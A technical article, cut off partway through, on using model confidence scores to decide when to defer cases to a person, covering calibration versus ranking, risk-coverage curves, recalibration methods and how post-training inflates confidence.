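# Model confidence as a deferral signal when errors are systematically overconfident

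## Deferral, confidence scores and two ways of being overconfident

In a deferral system, a machine-learning model answers some cases and another decision-maker, usually a person or a stronger model, handles the rest. Each of the model's answers has a numerical confidence score. The system keeps the answer if its score is at or above a threshold and passes the case on otherwise. This saves work at a tolerable error rate only if wrong answers tend to score lower than right ones.

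*GLiDE* (Allahyar, White and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of "decision models" from the company Fastino Labs. Each model reads a context, a question and a list of options, and returns a probability for each option. In the paper's customer service example, a parcel has arrived damaged, with two photos attached, and the software has to choose the next step. The illustrative probabilities are 0.64 for refund, 0.21 for replace, 0.11 for escalate and 0.04 for ask for more information. The system chooses refund because it has the highest probability, and uses that probability as its confidence score. If the shop has set its threshold at 0.8, the score is too low and a member of staff gets the case. Had refund scored 0.93, the system would have issued the refund without anyone looking at the photos.

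The developers also report how such a threshold performs on a sample of questions from the Hugging Face Decision Index, a public ranking that Fastino does not run. GLiDE V1.2 gets 81.5% of the questions right if it answers them all. With the threshold at 0.8, the system keeps 67.9% of the answers, and 95.0% of those are right. Per 1,000 questions, it keeps 34 wrong answers and defers 321 questions. The model would have answered about 170 of the deferred questions correctly, so a little over half of the deferrals were unnecessary.

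Selective classification is the study of when a model should give or withhold an answer. Withholding is usually called abstention, and nobody is designated to take over the withheld cases. Learning to defer trains the deferral rule on data that show when the model and the second decision-maker are each right. A cascade is a sequence of models, usually ordered from cheap to expensive to run, in which each model keeps a case or passes it to the next.

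### The selective classifier and its curve

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, use the standard definition of a selective classifier as a pair (h, g), where the predictor h maps a case x to an answer and g assigns that answer a score. Given a threshold τ, the system outputs h(x) if g(x) ≥ τ and nothing otherwise. It helps to consider h and g separately, because a good predictor can have a poor score.

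Two quantities describe what a threshold does:

- coverage = (cases with g(x) ≥ τ) / (all cases)
- selective risk = (wrong answers with g(x) ≥ τ) / (cases with g(x) ≥ τ)

For GLiDE V1.2, a threshold of 0.8 gives 67.9% coverage and 5.0% selective risk, and a threshold of 0.9 gives 56.0% coverage and 2.6% selective risk. Plotting these pairs for every threshold gives the risk-coverage curve. If the score is useful, risk falls as coverage shrinks, but a useless score gives a flat curve at the model's overall error rate, because raising the threshold removes right and wrong answers in the same proportion.

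The natural benchmark is an oracle that discards every wrong answer before any right one. If the model's overall accuracy is a, the oracle's selective risk is zero up to a coverage of a and 1 − a/c at any larger coverage c. At a threshold of 0.6, GLiDE V1.2 has a coverage of 82.9% and an accuracy of 89.5%, while the oracle would reach 98.3% at the same coverage. Rabanser and Papernot bound this kind of gap by a sum of terms, including label noise, the model's limits and random variation from a finite sample. The term that matters most for deferral is ranking error, the accuracy a system loses because its score selects the wrong cases to keep.

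### Chow's rule

The best choice among the trade-offs on the curve depends on how bad errors and deferrals are. Chow (1957), working on machines that read printed characters, assigned a weight to each outcome (error, rejection, correct recognition) and looked for the rule with the lowest expected loss. His 1970 paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, derived the general relation between the error and rejection rates.

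Suppose a wrong answer carries a loss of 20, a deferral a loss of 1 and a right answer no loss, and let p be the probability that the model's answer is right. The expected loss is 20 × (1 − p) from keeping the answer and 1 from deferring. Keeping the answer is therefore at least as good when 20 × (1 − p) ≤ 1, or p ≥ 0.95. In general, if an error has loss e and a deferral has loss d, the threshold on p is 1 − d/e. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with a loss of 0.2 for deferral and 1 for an error, where the threshold is 0.8. It points out that the rule doesn't require the exact probability, because once p is known to exceed 0.8, the decision is the same whether p is 0.88 or 0.96.

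Giving every deferral the same penalty of 1 is a simplification, because the second decision-maker also makes mistakes, and makes more of them on some cases than on others. A learned deferral rule can account for this.

Some organisations cannot put a price on an error but can set a goal such as "no more than 2% wrong among the kept answers" or "the staff can handle 30% of the cases". Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that these goals lead to a rule of the same form as Chow's: order the cases by their risk of error, keep those below a cut-off, and if necessary randomise among cases exactly at it. A score therefore need not be a probability. If it puts the cases in the right order, a suitable cut-off exists for each goal, though finding it still requires labelled cases. An organisation that sets its threshold at 0.95 because Chow's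 formula gives 0.95 is relying on the score's numerical value as well as on its order.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds* showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class instead. To see the effect of such errors, suppose that answers with a score of 0.95 are in fact right 80% of the time. With the figures above, each one the system keeps has an expected cost of 20 × 0.20 = 4, against 1 for deferring it. If half of all cases are of this sort and the system defers the other half, the average cost per case is 2.5. Sending every case to a person would have cost 1, so the shop would be better off without the model.

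### Where the score comes from

A classifier gives each option in a fixed list a probability, and its confidence score is usually the largest of these, called the maximum class probability. GLiDE uses this score. A language model gives a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) it produces, and some average or product of these over the answer gives a token-probability score. A user can also ask the model to write down how sure it is, such as "90%", and this figure is its stated confidence. *I-CALM* (2026) cites earlier systems that set thresholds on stated confidence and others that set them on token probabilities.

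The remaining two take more work. Agreement between samples means asking the model the same question several times and counting how many answers have the same meaning. A probe is a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activations whether the answer is right. All five produce a number that is compared with a threshold, so the definitions above apply to each.

### Calibration and ranking are different properties

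A confidence score is well calibrated if it matches accuracy, so that 80% of the answers scored 0.8 are right. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures miscalibration by grouping answers into bins by confidence and averaging the absolute gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by the bin's share of the answers. Ranking quality is how well the score places right answers above wrong ones, regardless of its actual values. The common measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. At 0.5, the score ranks answers no better than chance, and below 0.5, it tends to rank wrong answers above right ones.

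An invented example shows how much the two can differ. A model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right, and the table compares three scores for the same answers. The penalty is again 20 for an error and 1 for a deferral.

| Score | Values | ECE | AUROC | Cost at threshold 0.95 | Lowest cost at any threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.80 on every answer | 0 | 0.50 | 100 | 100 |
| Inflated, order intact | 1.00 on the 80 right answers, 0.97 on the 20 wrong ones | 0.19 | 1.00 | 400 | 20 |
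| Inflated, order damaged | 1.00 on 71 right and 14 wrong answers, 0.60 on 9 right and 6 wrong | 0.14 | 0.59 | 295 | 100 |

The flat score is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help in choosing which cases to defer. Chow's rule defers all 100, as if there were no model. The score with its order intact is the most useful of the three, although it has the worst ECE. Taken at face value, it also has the worst outcome, because 0.97 clears the threshold and all 20 errors go through. Raising the threshold to 0.98 defers those 20 and nothing else. Changing the threshold doesn't rescue the score with its order damaged. Keeping its 85 answers at 1.00 gives a loss of 280, because 14 of them are wrong, while deferring them gives a loss of 85, so the threshold with the lowest loss defers every case.

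Milder versions of this occur in practice. *Chinese Decision* (2026) compares three models of 0.8, 2 and 4 billion parameters. The largest has a higher ECE but is the best for deferral by threshold. Withholding the least confident fifth of its hard decisions leaves 94.72% accuracy on the rest, compared with 93.24% and 92.53% for the smaller two. Part of that lead comes from the largest model's higher overall accuracy, but a measure that removes the effect of overall accuracy ranks the models in the same order.

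The two properties can also fail together. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) examined a clinical model that predicts 25 medical conditions. The worse the model's calibration on patients who had a condition, the less its predictions improved as the system dropped low-confidence cases. For some conditions, the predictions got worse. One would expect this pattern if the model were more miscalibrated for some patients than for others.

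### Uniform inflation and confident errors

The effect of overconfidence on deferral depends on where it falls. Uniform inflation is overconfidence that raises all scores by an increasing function. For example, a true 0.60 comes out as 0.90, a true 0.80 as 0.95 and a true 0.95 as 0.99. The scores are wrong but their order is unchanged, so the risk-coverage curve is also unchanged and only the threshold is misplaced. Recalibration with an increasing function corrects the scores but, as Rabanser and Papernot note, does not change which answers are kept at any given coverage.

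A confident error is a wrong answer whose score falls in the same range as those of the right answers the system keeps. The 14 wrong answers at 1.00 in the table are examples. Any threshold that removes them also removes the right answers with the same score. Correcting the scores helps only by showing that the whole group is less reliable than it looked.

Chow's rule already allows for some confident errors when it sets the threshold. If 0.95 really means 0.95, one in twenty answers kept at that score will be wrong. These errors are random, so they do not cluster on one type of case, and a fresh sample from the model may well be right. Systematically overconfident errors recur, either on an identifiable kind of input or every time the model is asked the same question. Suppose the shop's policy is to replace damaged electronics, but the model answers "refund" with a confidence of 0.97 for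 every such parcel, even when asked again. If 30 parcels in 1,000 are of this kind, the system keeps 30 wrong answers at a total cost of 600, whereas deferring them would have cost 30.

Average calibration can hide overconfidence in one category. Answers given 0.95 confidence may be right 95% of the time overall, while those about electronics are right far less often and the rest slightly more often. *Post-Calibration Reliability Reranking of Relevance Decisions via Label-wise Monotone Projection* (2026) starts from the same observation, that predictions with equal calibrated confidence can carry different risks of error.

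Confident errors are common enough to matter. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined all answers with a mean confidence of 0.95 or more from two open language models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-8B. Only 74.6% of Mistral's and 73.8% of Qwen's were right. Discarding the least confident fifth raised accuracy to 77.7% and 79.3%, still far below 95%. These figures imply that 62% and 52% of the discarded answers were right. Any score ranks answers less well within such a narrow band than over its full range, so the results understate how useful confidence is across all questions. But a system with a threshold of 0.95 would keep exactly the answers in this band.

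High confidence on wrong answers does not by itself show which kind of overconfidence a model has. In a pilot for *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna answered multiple-choice questions about legal holdings, the rulings a case stands for. When the list contained no correct holding, the model still picked an answer 60% of the time, and its stated confidence on those wrong picks averaged 0.91. Deferring whenever stated confidence fell below 0.90 nevertheless cut the wrong picks to about the level achieved by a separate decision model with a veto. The scores therefore still partly ranked wrong answers below right ones, though finding that threshold required labelled data.

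Both kinds of overconfidence can appear on a single task. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) tested stated confidence on rare diseases and found it badly overconfident, with AUROC ranging from near chance to 0.90 (Qwen-32B). Qwen-32B ranked its answers well but got so few diagnoses right that, even if it answered only one case in ten and chose those cases perfectly, its accuracy could not exceed 43%.

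One therefore needs to know whether a deferral system's scores are too high but still rank its answers correctly, or whether its wrong answers score about as high as its right ones. In the second case, if the errors also repeat, it is unclear which parts of the system still work: the score, the threshold, the learned deferral rule, the second decision-maker, or the tests used to validate the system.

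## When inflated confidence still ranks answers and when it does not

Uniform inflation keeps the answers in the same order, so it only misplaces the deferral threshold. If inflation changes the order, moving the threshold may help little, and rescaling the scores usually helps no more.

### A strictly increasing distortion keeps the same answers

Suppose s(x) is an accurate score for case x, but the system receives f(s(x)), where f is strictly increasing (a higher input always gives a higher output).

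1. Take any threshold τ on the accurate score. Because f never reverses or merges two values, s(x) ≥ τ holds exactly when f(s(x)) ≥ f(τ).
2. A threshold of f(τ) on the distorted score therefore keeps the same cases as a threshold of τ on the accurate one.
3. Coverage and selective risk depend only on which cases the system keeps, so both are unchanged.
4. This is true for every τ. The two scores have the same risk-coverage curve and, since AUROC only compares pairs of answers, the same AUROC.

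An operator can correct the threshold without knowing f. They sort some labelled cases by the distorted score, compute the selective risk at each coverage, pick an acceptable point and use the score there as the threshold. In the earlier example of uniform inflation, a true 0.80 came out as 0.95, so an operator who wanted to keep everything above a true 0.80 would set the threshold at 0.95.

In *Beyond Confidence*, Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026) make the same argument and test its implications on seven models that classify code. They fitted three recalibration methods on validation data and measured the results on separate test data. One task was to find vulnerable functions in C programs. For CodeBERT, a small code model, recalibration made one score a much better probability, cutting its ECE from 12.9% to about 2.2%. But it hardly improved the choice of what to defer, since the area under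 the accuracy-rejection curve, which averages the accuracy of the kept answers over all deferral rates, stayed near 0.754.

The argument fails if the inflation depends on anything besides the accurate score. Suppose the shop's model gives 0.93 to an answer about clothing that has a 0.90 chance of being right, and 0.97 to an answer about electronics that has a 0.20 chance. A higher score may still mean a more reliable answer within each category, but the order across categories is wrong, so no single threshold keeps the clothing answer while deferring the electronics one. The argument also fails if f gives different accurate scores the same inflated score, as when a model writes "95%" beside answers with very different chances of being right.

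### A score that gets worse as the threshold rises

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong, and the errors fall as follows when one sorts the answers by score.

| Position by score | Answers | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 500 | 500 | 40, spread evenly | 92% |
| Next 300 | 300 | 0 | 100% |
| Lowest 200 | 200 | 60 | 70% |

With no deferral, selective risk is 10%. Deferring the 200 least confident answers removes 60 errors and leaves 40 among 800, which is 5%. Deferring the 500 least confident removes another 300 answers, all correct, and leaves the same 40 errors among 500, which is 8%. Raising the threshold further leaves the risk at about 8%, because right and wrong answers are then deferred in equal proportion. A manager who raises the threshold after a complaint could more than double the staff's workload and make the automatic answers less reliable.

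This problem is hard to detect from AUROC. There are 900 × 100 = 90,000 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Each of the 60 low-scored errors has 760 right answers in the groups above it and, if errors are spread evenly within the lowest group too, about 70 more above it in that group. Each of the 40 confident errors has about 230 right answers above it. The right answer therefore has the higher score in about 60 × 830 + 40 × 230 = 59,000 pairs, so AUROC is about 0.66. A score that ranked answers moderately well over its whole range could have the same AUROC, but deferring more answers based on that score would keep reducing the risk.

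With the costs used earlier, 20 for an error and 1 for a deferral, no threshold on this score does better than sending all 1,000 cases to a person, which costs 1,000. Keeping the top 800 answers leaves 40 errors and 200 deferrals, for a total of 40 × 20 + 200 = 1,000. Every other threshold that keeps any answers costs more.

Real classifiers can have curves of this shape. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (Cattelan and Silva, 2023) plots one for EfficientNet-V2-XL, an accurate image classifier trained on ImageNet. When the maximum class probability is used as the confidence score, the model's selective risk never falls below 5%, and at low coverage the risk rises as the system defers more. A less accurate model in the same plot reaches 2% risk at 36.2% coverage.

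### What recalibration does to the forty errors

Post-hoc recalibration fits a function that turns a trained model's scores into better probabilities. One such method, isotonic regression, finds the non-decreasing function of the score that best matches the observed right and wrong answers. Where a higher-scored group is less accurate than a lower-scored one, the method pools the two and assigns their joint accuracy to both.

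In the example, the 500 most confident answers are 92% accurate and the next 300 are 100% accurate, so confidence ranks the two groups in the wrong order. Isotonic regression pools them and gives all 800 answers a score of 95%, because 760 are right. The lowest 200 get 70%. Calibration on these data is now perfect, with an ECE of zero, but the 40 errors among the 800 have the same score as the 760 right answers. A threshold can keep all 800 at 5% risk or none of them, so no threshold that keeps any answers can reach 2% risk.

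Pooling raises AUROC from 0.66 to 0.72 because the old order within the top 800 was worse than random, and ties are better than that. If the staff could take only 500 cases and the system chose the 500 answers to keep at random from the pool, about 5% of the kept answers would be wrong instead of 8%. Isotonic regression can't improve on this here, because it can replace the misleading order with ties but can't rank the tied answers.

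Isotonic regression leaves the kept set identical at each coverage only where the fitted function is strictly increasing, although Rabanser and Papernot state the result without this condition. Elsewhere, it pools many different scores into one value, which Rathnasuriya and Yang call bucket collapse. If the threshold falls on that value, arbitrary tie-breaking decides which answers the system keeps. Pooling never discards a helpful order on the data used for fitting, because the method pools only where a higher score did not go with higher accuracy. On new cases, some of the discarded order may have been helpful, especially if the calibration set was small.

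Histogram binning creates ties more directly, because it divides the scores into a few intervals and replaces every score in an interval with the accuracy observed there. With intervals 0.1 wide, answers at 0.91 and 0.99 get the same value, so the system can no longer defer the answer at 0.91 first. Rabanser and Papernot therefore advise against using it for deferral.

Another remedy is to defer the top 500 answers as well as the lowest 200. A rule that doesn't have to follow the order of the scores could do this, and the 300 remaining answers in the table would all be right. The cost would fall to 700. But the shop would be deferring 460 right answers to catch 40 wrong ones, and relying on an unusual pattern to continue in future cases. It needs information that the score does not contain to separate those 40 errors from the right answers.

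### The selective classification gap

Rabanser and Papernot compare a score with the oracle described earlier, whose accuracy at each coverage they call the perfect-ordering bound. The selective classification gap, Δ(c), is this bound minus the real system's accuracy at the same coverage. In the 1,000-answer example, the oracle makes no errors up to 90% coverage, so the gap there equals the system's error rate, which is 0.05 at 80% coverage and 0.08 at 50%.

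Their main theorem bounds the gap by a sum of error terms:

Δ(c) ≤ ε_Bayes(c) + ε_approx(c) + ε_rank(c) + ε_stat + ε_misc(c)

- ε_Bayes(c) is label noise: the error rate that even the best possible classifier would have on the kept cases, because the input does not settle the answer.
- ε_approx(c) stands for the model's limits, or how much worse it does on the kept cases than the best possible classifier.
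- ε_rank(c) is the accuracy lost because the score selects the wrong cases to keep.
- ε_stat is sampling error from a finite test set. It shrinks with the square root of the number of test cases, so halving it takes four times as many.
- ε_misc(c) covers imperfect training and distribution shift, which means that the cases in use differ from those in the training data. Ties and noise in the choice of threshold add smaller amounts.

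The ranking term needs a definition of its own. Let η(x) be the probability that the model's answer is right, given everything about the input x. Let A be the set of cases that the score selects at coverage c, and A* the set of the same size with the highest values of η. Then

ε_rank(c) = (average η over A*) − (average η over A)

The ranking term is never negative, and it is zero when the score selects a set as good as A*. It compares the score's selection with the best selection possible from the inputs alone, whereas the oracle also uses the outcomes. This difference matters for confident errors because the same 40 errors can produce two different ranking terms.

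Suppose the 40 errors are systematic, like the damaged electronics for which the model always answers "refund". Then η is 0 for those inputs, and an ideal score would put them last. At 80% coverage, the best possible selection replaces them with 40 of the lowest 200 answers. If each of those has a 70% chance of being right, about 12 will be wrong, which gives an error rate of 1.5%, against 5% for the actual selection. The ranking term is therefore 0.035, most of the gap of 0.05. Suppose instead that each of the top 500 answers has the same 8% chance of being wrong and nothing in the inputs distinguishes them. The best 800 cases by η are then the 800 that the score selects, so the ranking term is zero and no better score exists, although the gap is still 0.05. A new score could therefore catch the systematic errors but not the others, even though a threshold on the old score treats both kinds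 alike.

The theorem gives an upper limit on the gap, not a breakdown of it. Its terms can add up to more than the gap because they count a confident error on a clear-cut case twice, once as a limit of the model, which could have answered correctly, and once as a ranking failure. The verbal description of ε_approx is safer to use than the printed formula, which doesn't match it. With two classes labelled 0 and 1, the formula assigns the largest possible error to a certain and correct prediction of class 0.

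The paper averages the gap over all coverages from 0 to 1 to get the excess area under the risk-coverage curve, or E-AURC. An ideal score has an E-AURC of zero, and the 1,000-answer example has one of about 0.069. Cattelan and Silva point out that E-AURC depends heavily on the model's accuracy. A model with a 1% error rate and a random confidence score would have an E-AURC of about 0.01, which looks far better than 0.069. They therefore divide the model's E-AURC by the E-AURC of a random score for the same model. On this normalised scale, 0 is ideal and 1 is random, and the example comes to 0.73.

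*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) objects to any averaging of selective risk over thresholds, because selective risk describes a single operating point. It proposes generalised risk instead, which is in effect the error rate among kept answers multiplied by coverage. In the example, generalised risk is 4% at both 80% and 50% coverage, since the system keeps 40 errors per 1,000 cases at each. This measure avoids giving too much weight to the few answers kept at low coverage, but it hides the rise in the error rate from 5% to 8%, which a customer who gets an automatic answer would care about.

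### Four scores compared

Rabanser and Papernot compared four ways of producing a score on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 categories. They used three networks of increasing size and averaged the results over five training runs.

- Plain softmax: the maximum class probability, with no correction. Softmax is the function that turns a network's raw outputs, called logits, into probabilities.
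- Temperature scaling: the same score after dividing all logits by one number, T, chosen on held-out data. A T above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme.
- Self-adaptive training: a training method that revises the labels of uncertain examples as it goes along and adds an "abstain" option.
- Deep ensemble: five networks trained from different random starting points, with their outputs averaged.

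Temperature scaling reduced ECE on all three networks but left the gap largely unchanged. Self-adaptive training improved both measures slightly. Ensembles reduced the gap most, but the ensemble of the smallest network still had an E-AURC of 0.065 with an ECE of only 0.019, so much of the ranking problem remained despite good calibration.

*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) gives fuller figures for the same comparison on StanfordCars, where the task is to tell 196 kinds of car apart. The gap is again the area across all coverage levels.

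| Network | Measure | Plain softmax | Temperature scaling | Self-adaptive training | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN | Gap | 0.176 | 0.177 | 0.166 | 0.159 |
| Small CNN | ECE | 0.110 | 0.025 | 0.058 | 0.025 |
| ResNet-18 | Gap | 0.030 | 0.029 | 0.26 (as printed) | 0.022 |
| ResNet-18 | ECE | 0.040 | 0.027 | 0.037 | 0.025 |
| WideResNet-50 | Gap | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.23 (as printed) | 0.020 |
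| WideResNet-50 | ECE | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.015 | 0.015 |

The values 0.26 and 0.23 are probably misprints for 0.026 and 0.023, since the accompanying text describes self-adaptive training as an improvement. The comparison is clearest on the small network, where temperature scaling and the ensemble both have an ECE of 0.025 but have gaps of 0.177 and 0.159, respectively.

An ensemble can reorder answers because its members disagree more on some cases than on others. Suppose three of five networks give "refund" a probability of 0.97 and the other two give it 0.10. The average is about 0.62, so the answer goes to a person, although a single network that gave it 0.97 would have kept it. If all five give 0.97 to the same wrong answer, the average is also 0.97 and the answer is still kept. Members trained on the same data can easily share such an error, so an ensemble works better against errors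 that vary between training runs than against errors that come from the data.

The table also doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from reordering, because it doesn't hold accuracy constant. An ensemble usually gets more answers right than one network does, and E-AURC tends to fall as accuracy rises. Cattelan and Silva cite several papers suggesting that ensembles may be better predictors with no special advantage in estimating uncertainty, and they leave ensembles out of their own study.

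Rabanser and Papernot also ran a small test on language models, using the 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 and taking the probability of the first answer token as the score. Temperature scaling again lowered ECE without reducing the gap, while an ensemble of five fine-tuned copies reduced both. On the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, E-AURC was 0.018 for the easiest quarter of the questions and 0.316 for the noisiest quarter. Accuracy presumably differed between those quarters too, so label noise may not explain the whole difference in E-AURC.

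### Does calibration help, hurt or do nothing?

Published results on whether calibration helps detect a model's errors look contradictory. Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking confidence calibration for failure prediction*, found that calibration methods can make error detection worse. Galil and colleagues (2023), in a study of 523 ImageNet classifiers, found that temperature scaling can improve it. According to Cattelan and Silva, scaling in that study improved some models and harmed others.

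Part of the disagreement arises because "calibration" covers methods that affect the order of the scores very differently. Zhu and colleagues tested methods including mixup, which trains a network on blends of two images and their labels, and a penalty on large logits. These methods change the network itself, so they can change its answers and the order of those answers as well as the scale of the scores. The invariance argument does not apply to them because it covers only strictly increasing functions applied to finished scores.

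Temperature scaling, which divides the logits by T, can change how confidence ranks cases when there are three or more options. It never changes which option comes first for a given case, and with two options it never changes the order of cases either. Rabanser and Papernot give an example with two cases whose logits are (−2, −3, −3) and (0, −0.1, −3). At T = 1 their maximum probabilities are 0.576 and 0.512, so the first case ranks higher. At T = 3 they are 0.411 and 0.428, so the second case ranks higher.

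This happens because a higher temperature raises the probability of options far behind the leader much more than that of close ones. In the first case, the leader has two moderately distant rivals, and both gain a lot of probability. In the second, the close rival was already almost level with the leader and can gain little, so only the remote one takes much probability from the leader. The maximum probability depends on all the rivals together, and changing T changes how much each one counts.

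When two cases change places in the confidence ranking at some temperature, they stay in their new order past that temperature unless they cross again. The number of reversed pairs therefore depends on the model and on the range of temperatures tried. This weakens Rabanser and Papernot's argument that the effect should be small because two cases change places only at isolated temperatures.

Cattelan and Silva found some large reorderings when they studied 84 trained ImageNet classifiers. They tuned the scores on 5,000 labelled images and tested on the other 45,000, repeating this over ten random splits. With the plain maximum probability, EfficientNet-V2-XL had a normalised area of 0.440 and its risk never fell below 5%. Choosing T in the usual way, to make the probabilities fit the labels, reduced the area to 0.351, while choosing it to optimise the risk-coverage curve reduced it to 0.196.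 The best method reduced it to 0.169 and allowed a 2% error rate at 55.3% coverage.

That method computes its score without softmax. It subtracts the average logit from each logit, divides the results by their p-norm (a measure of their overall size) and takes the largest value as the score. With a high p, the p-norm depends mainly on the few largest logits. This helps when a network spreads too much probability over implausible options, which lowers the maximum probability by an amount unrelated to whether the top choice is right. Scores based on the largest logits are less sensitive to this spread. Even the difference between the two largest logits, with no tuning, had a normalised area of 0.194.

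The repair worked for 58 of the 84 classifiers. For the other 26, including the older VGG16, none of the methods gave a worthwhile gain over the maximum probability. The study's average gains count only improvements above a small minimum, on the assumption that a user would return to the original score if a new one did worse. The averages therefore don't measure how much harm a badly chosen method could do.

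Cattelan and Silva found that classifiers with very high maximum probabilities tended to rank their answers better, and that those whose poor ranking could be repaired were often underconfident. They concluded that their results disproved overconfidence as the cause of poor ranking, an explanation they had considered plausible. They suspect that training methods that soften the labels, such as mixup, are responsible. But they compared whole models by their general level of confidence. A model that ranks well on average can still have a group of confident errors, and such groups limit how far deferral can reduce the risk.

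In these results, whether a method helps depends on whether it changes the order of the answers and on what it optimises. A strictly increasing correction leaves the ranking unchanged. Fitting T to the labels may improve or worsen the ranking as a side effect, while fitting it to the risk-coverage curve optimises the ranking directly. But these tuned scores use only the information in the logits, so if the 40 confident errors have the same logits as right answers, they will still pass the deferral threshold.

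### Predicting the model's own errors

One can check whether a better score is available before designing one by training an auxiliary model to predict which answers are wrong and comparing its predictions with those implied by the original score. A score of 0.95, for example, implies a 5% chance of error. If the auxiliary model predicts errors more accurately, the inputs contain information that the original score does not reflect.

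Gollakota, Gopalan, Karan and colleagues (2025), in *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, connect this test to multicalibration. Multicalibration requires scores to match accuracy within every subgroup that a chosen class of functions can pick out from the data, whereas ordinary calibration requires this only on average over all answers. They prove that if an auxiliary model estimates the original model's loss better than the original does, it identifies a subgroup, in a generalised sense, where calibration fails. Conversely, such a failure can be used to build a better predictor of the loss.

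In the 1,000-answer example, isotonic regression gives the top 800 answers a score of 0.95 and the lowest 200 a score of 0.70. Suppose 50 of the top answers concern electronics, and these include all 40 confident errors. Calibration is perfect overall, but the electronics answers score 0.95 and are right 20% of the time. An auxiliary model that takes the product type as input can predict an 80% chance of error for those 50 and none for the other 750. The average squared error across all 1,000 answers then falls from 0.080 to 0.050, and the difference of 0.030 is the auxiliary model's advantage.

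Deferral improves more than you would expect from that figure. The system can now defer the 50 electronics cases along with the lowest 200 and keep 750 answers, all correct. The total cost is 250, whereas no threshold on the original score could bring it below 1,000. The 250 includes a cost of 10 for sending a person the ten electronics answers that were right.

Rabanser and Papernot ran a version of the test on image classifiers. They trained a network on 80% of the training images and used the rest to train a small auxiliary network that predicts errors from the main network's internal features. On CIFAR-10, which has only ten categories, the auxiliary network's advantage over each of the four scores grew little during training. On CIFAR-100, its advantage grew a lot against plain softmax and temperature scaling, but hardly at all against self-adaptive training and ensembles. On StanfordCars,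 it grew against every score except the ensemble's. These results agree with the comparison of gaps, but the experiment plots the change in advantage since the first round of training, not the advantage itself, so a flat line could still mean a constant advantage.

An auxiliary model can outperform a confidence score even when the score ranks answers correctly. The score in the earlier table gave 1.00 to every right answer and 0.97 to every wrong one, so its ranking was perfect, but it implied a 3% risk of error for answers that were certain to be wrong. An auxiliary model could easily estimate that risk more accurately, though it would only be correcting the scale. A test for lost ranking information should therefore recalibrate the score before comparing it with the auxiliary model, or compare the two by AUROC.

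The absence of an advantage is also easy to overinterpret. Rabanser and Papernot conclude that a model whose errors no auxiliary model can predict is close to the oracle. They support this with a bound on the ranking term, but the proof omits a factor of 1/c, so at 10% coverage the bound should be ten times as loose. More importantly, the oracle ranks answers using outcomes that the input may not determine. If nothing in the inputs distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, no auxiliary model can improve on the flat score of 0.80 in the earlier table, and deferral still can't reduce the error rate.

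The test also covers only the information the auxiliary model receives. Gollakota and colleagues show that predicting the loss is generally no easier than finding subgroups where calibration fails. An auxiliary model given only the confidence score cannot detect the electronics problem, and one given the product type can only if its training data contain enough labelled electronics cases.

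## How training makes wrong answers confident

Pretraining teaches a large language model to predict the next token in a vast collection of text and produces a base model. Post-training turns the base model into an instruct model, which answers questions and follows instructions. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers. Developers then add preference optimisation, which uses pairs of better and worse answers, or reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. Any of these post-training stages can raise the probability a model gives to its wrong answers.

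*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) found that large pretrained models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. A model further trained on human preferences was overconfident, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected this. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave an expected calibration error of 0.007 for the pretrained model on part of the MMLU benchmark and 0.074 after post-training. If one temperature can correct the scores, the inflation is probably fairly even across questions. But these results concern calibration, so they don't show whether post-training also damaged the ranking of answers by confidence.

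### What each training objective rewards

Suppose that, given what a model has learned, three answers to a question have chances of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 of being right. A well-calibrated model would give them those probabilities.

Pretraining pushes the model's probabilities towards the true chances. Its cross-entropy loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the text that came next. Suppose a question has three possible answers, with true chances of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. Averaged over many such questions, the loss is 1.08 if the model's probabilities match those chances, and 1.84 if they are 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. The true chances give the lowest average loss, so overconfidence raises it.

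**Supervised fine-tuning** (SFT) uses the same loss on different data, and researchers disagree about its effect. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, argue that SFT should produce good calibration because cross-entropy makes the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. *The Alignment Paradox* argues that SFT narrows the output distribution, because each example has a single target answer and the loss keeps falling as that answer's probability approaches 1. Both can be true, depending on the examples. If they resemble the cases the model sees later and show how often each answer is right, matching them gives calibrated scores. But if they give a short, definite answer to every question, including questions the base model could not answer, they show only that assistants give definite answers. The model may then give definite answers to unfamiliar questions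 too.

**Preference optimisation** widens the gap between two answers. In its most common form, direct preference optimisation (DPO), each training example has a preferred answer and a rejected one. Let Δ be the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer, minus the same amount for the rejected answer. The loss is

−ln σ(βΔ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

and β is a constant that sets the scale. The loss falls as βΔ grows, at a rate of σ(−βΔ). This is 0.50 when βΔ is 0, 0.12 when it is 2 and 0.02 when it is 4. It never reaches zero, so the model can always lower the loss by widening the margin, even if it has no knowledge that would justify preferring one answer.

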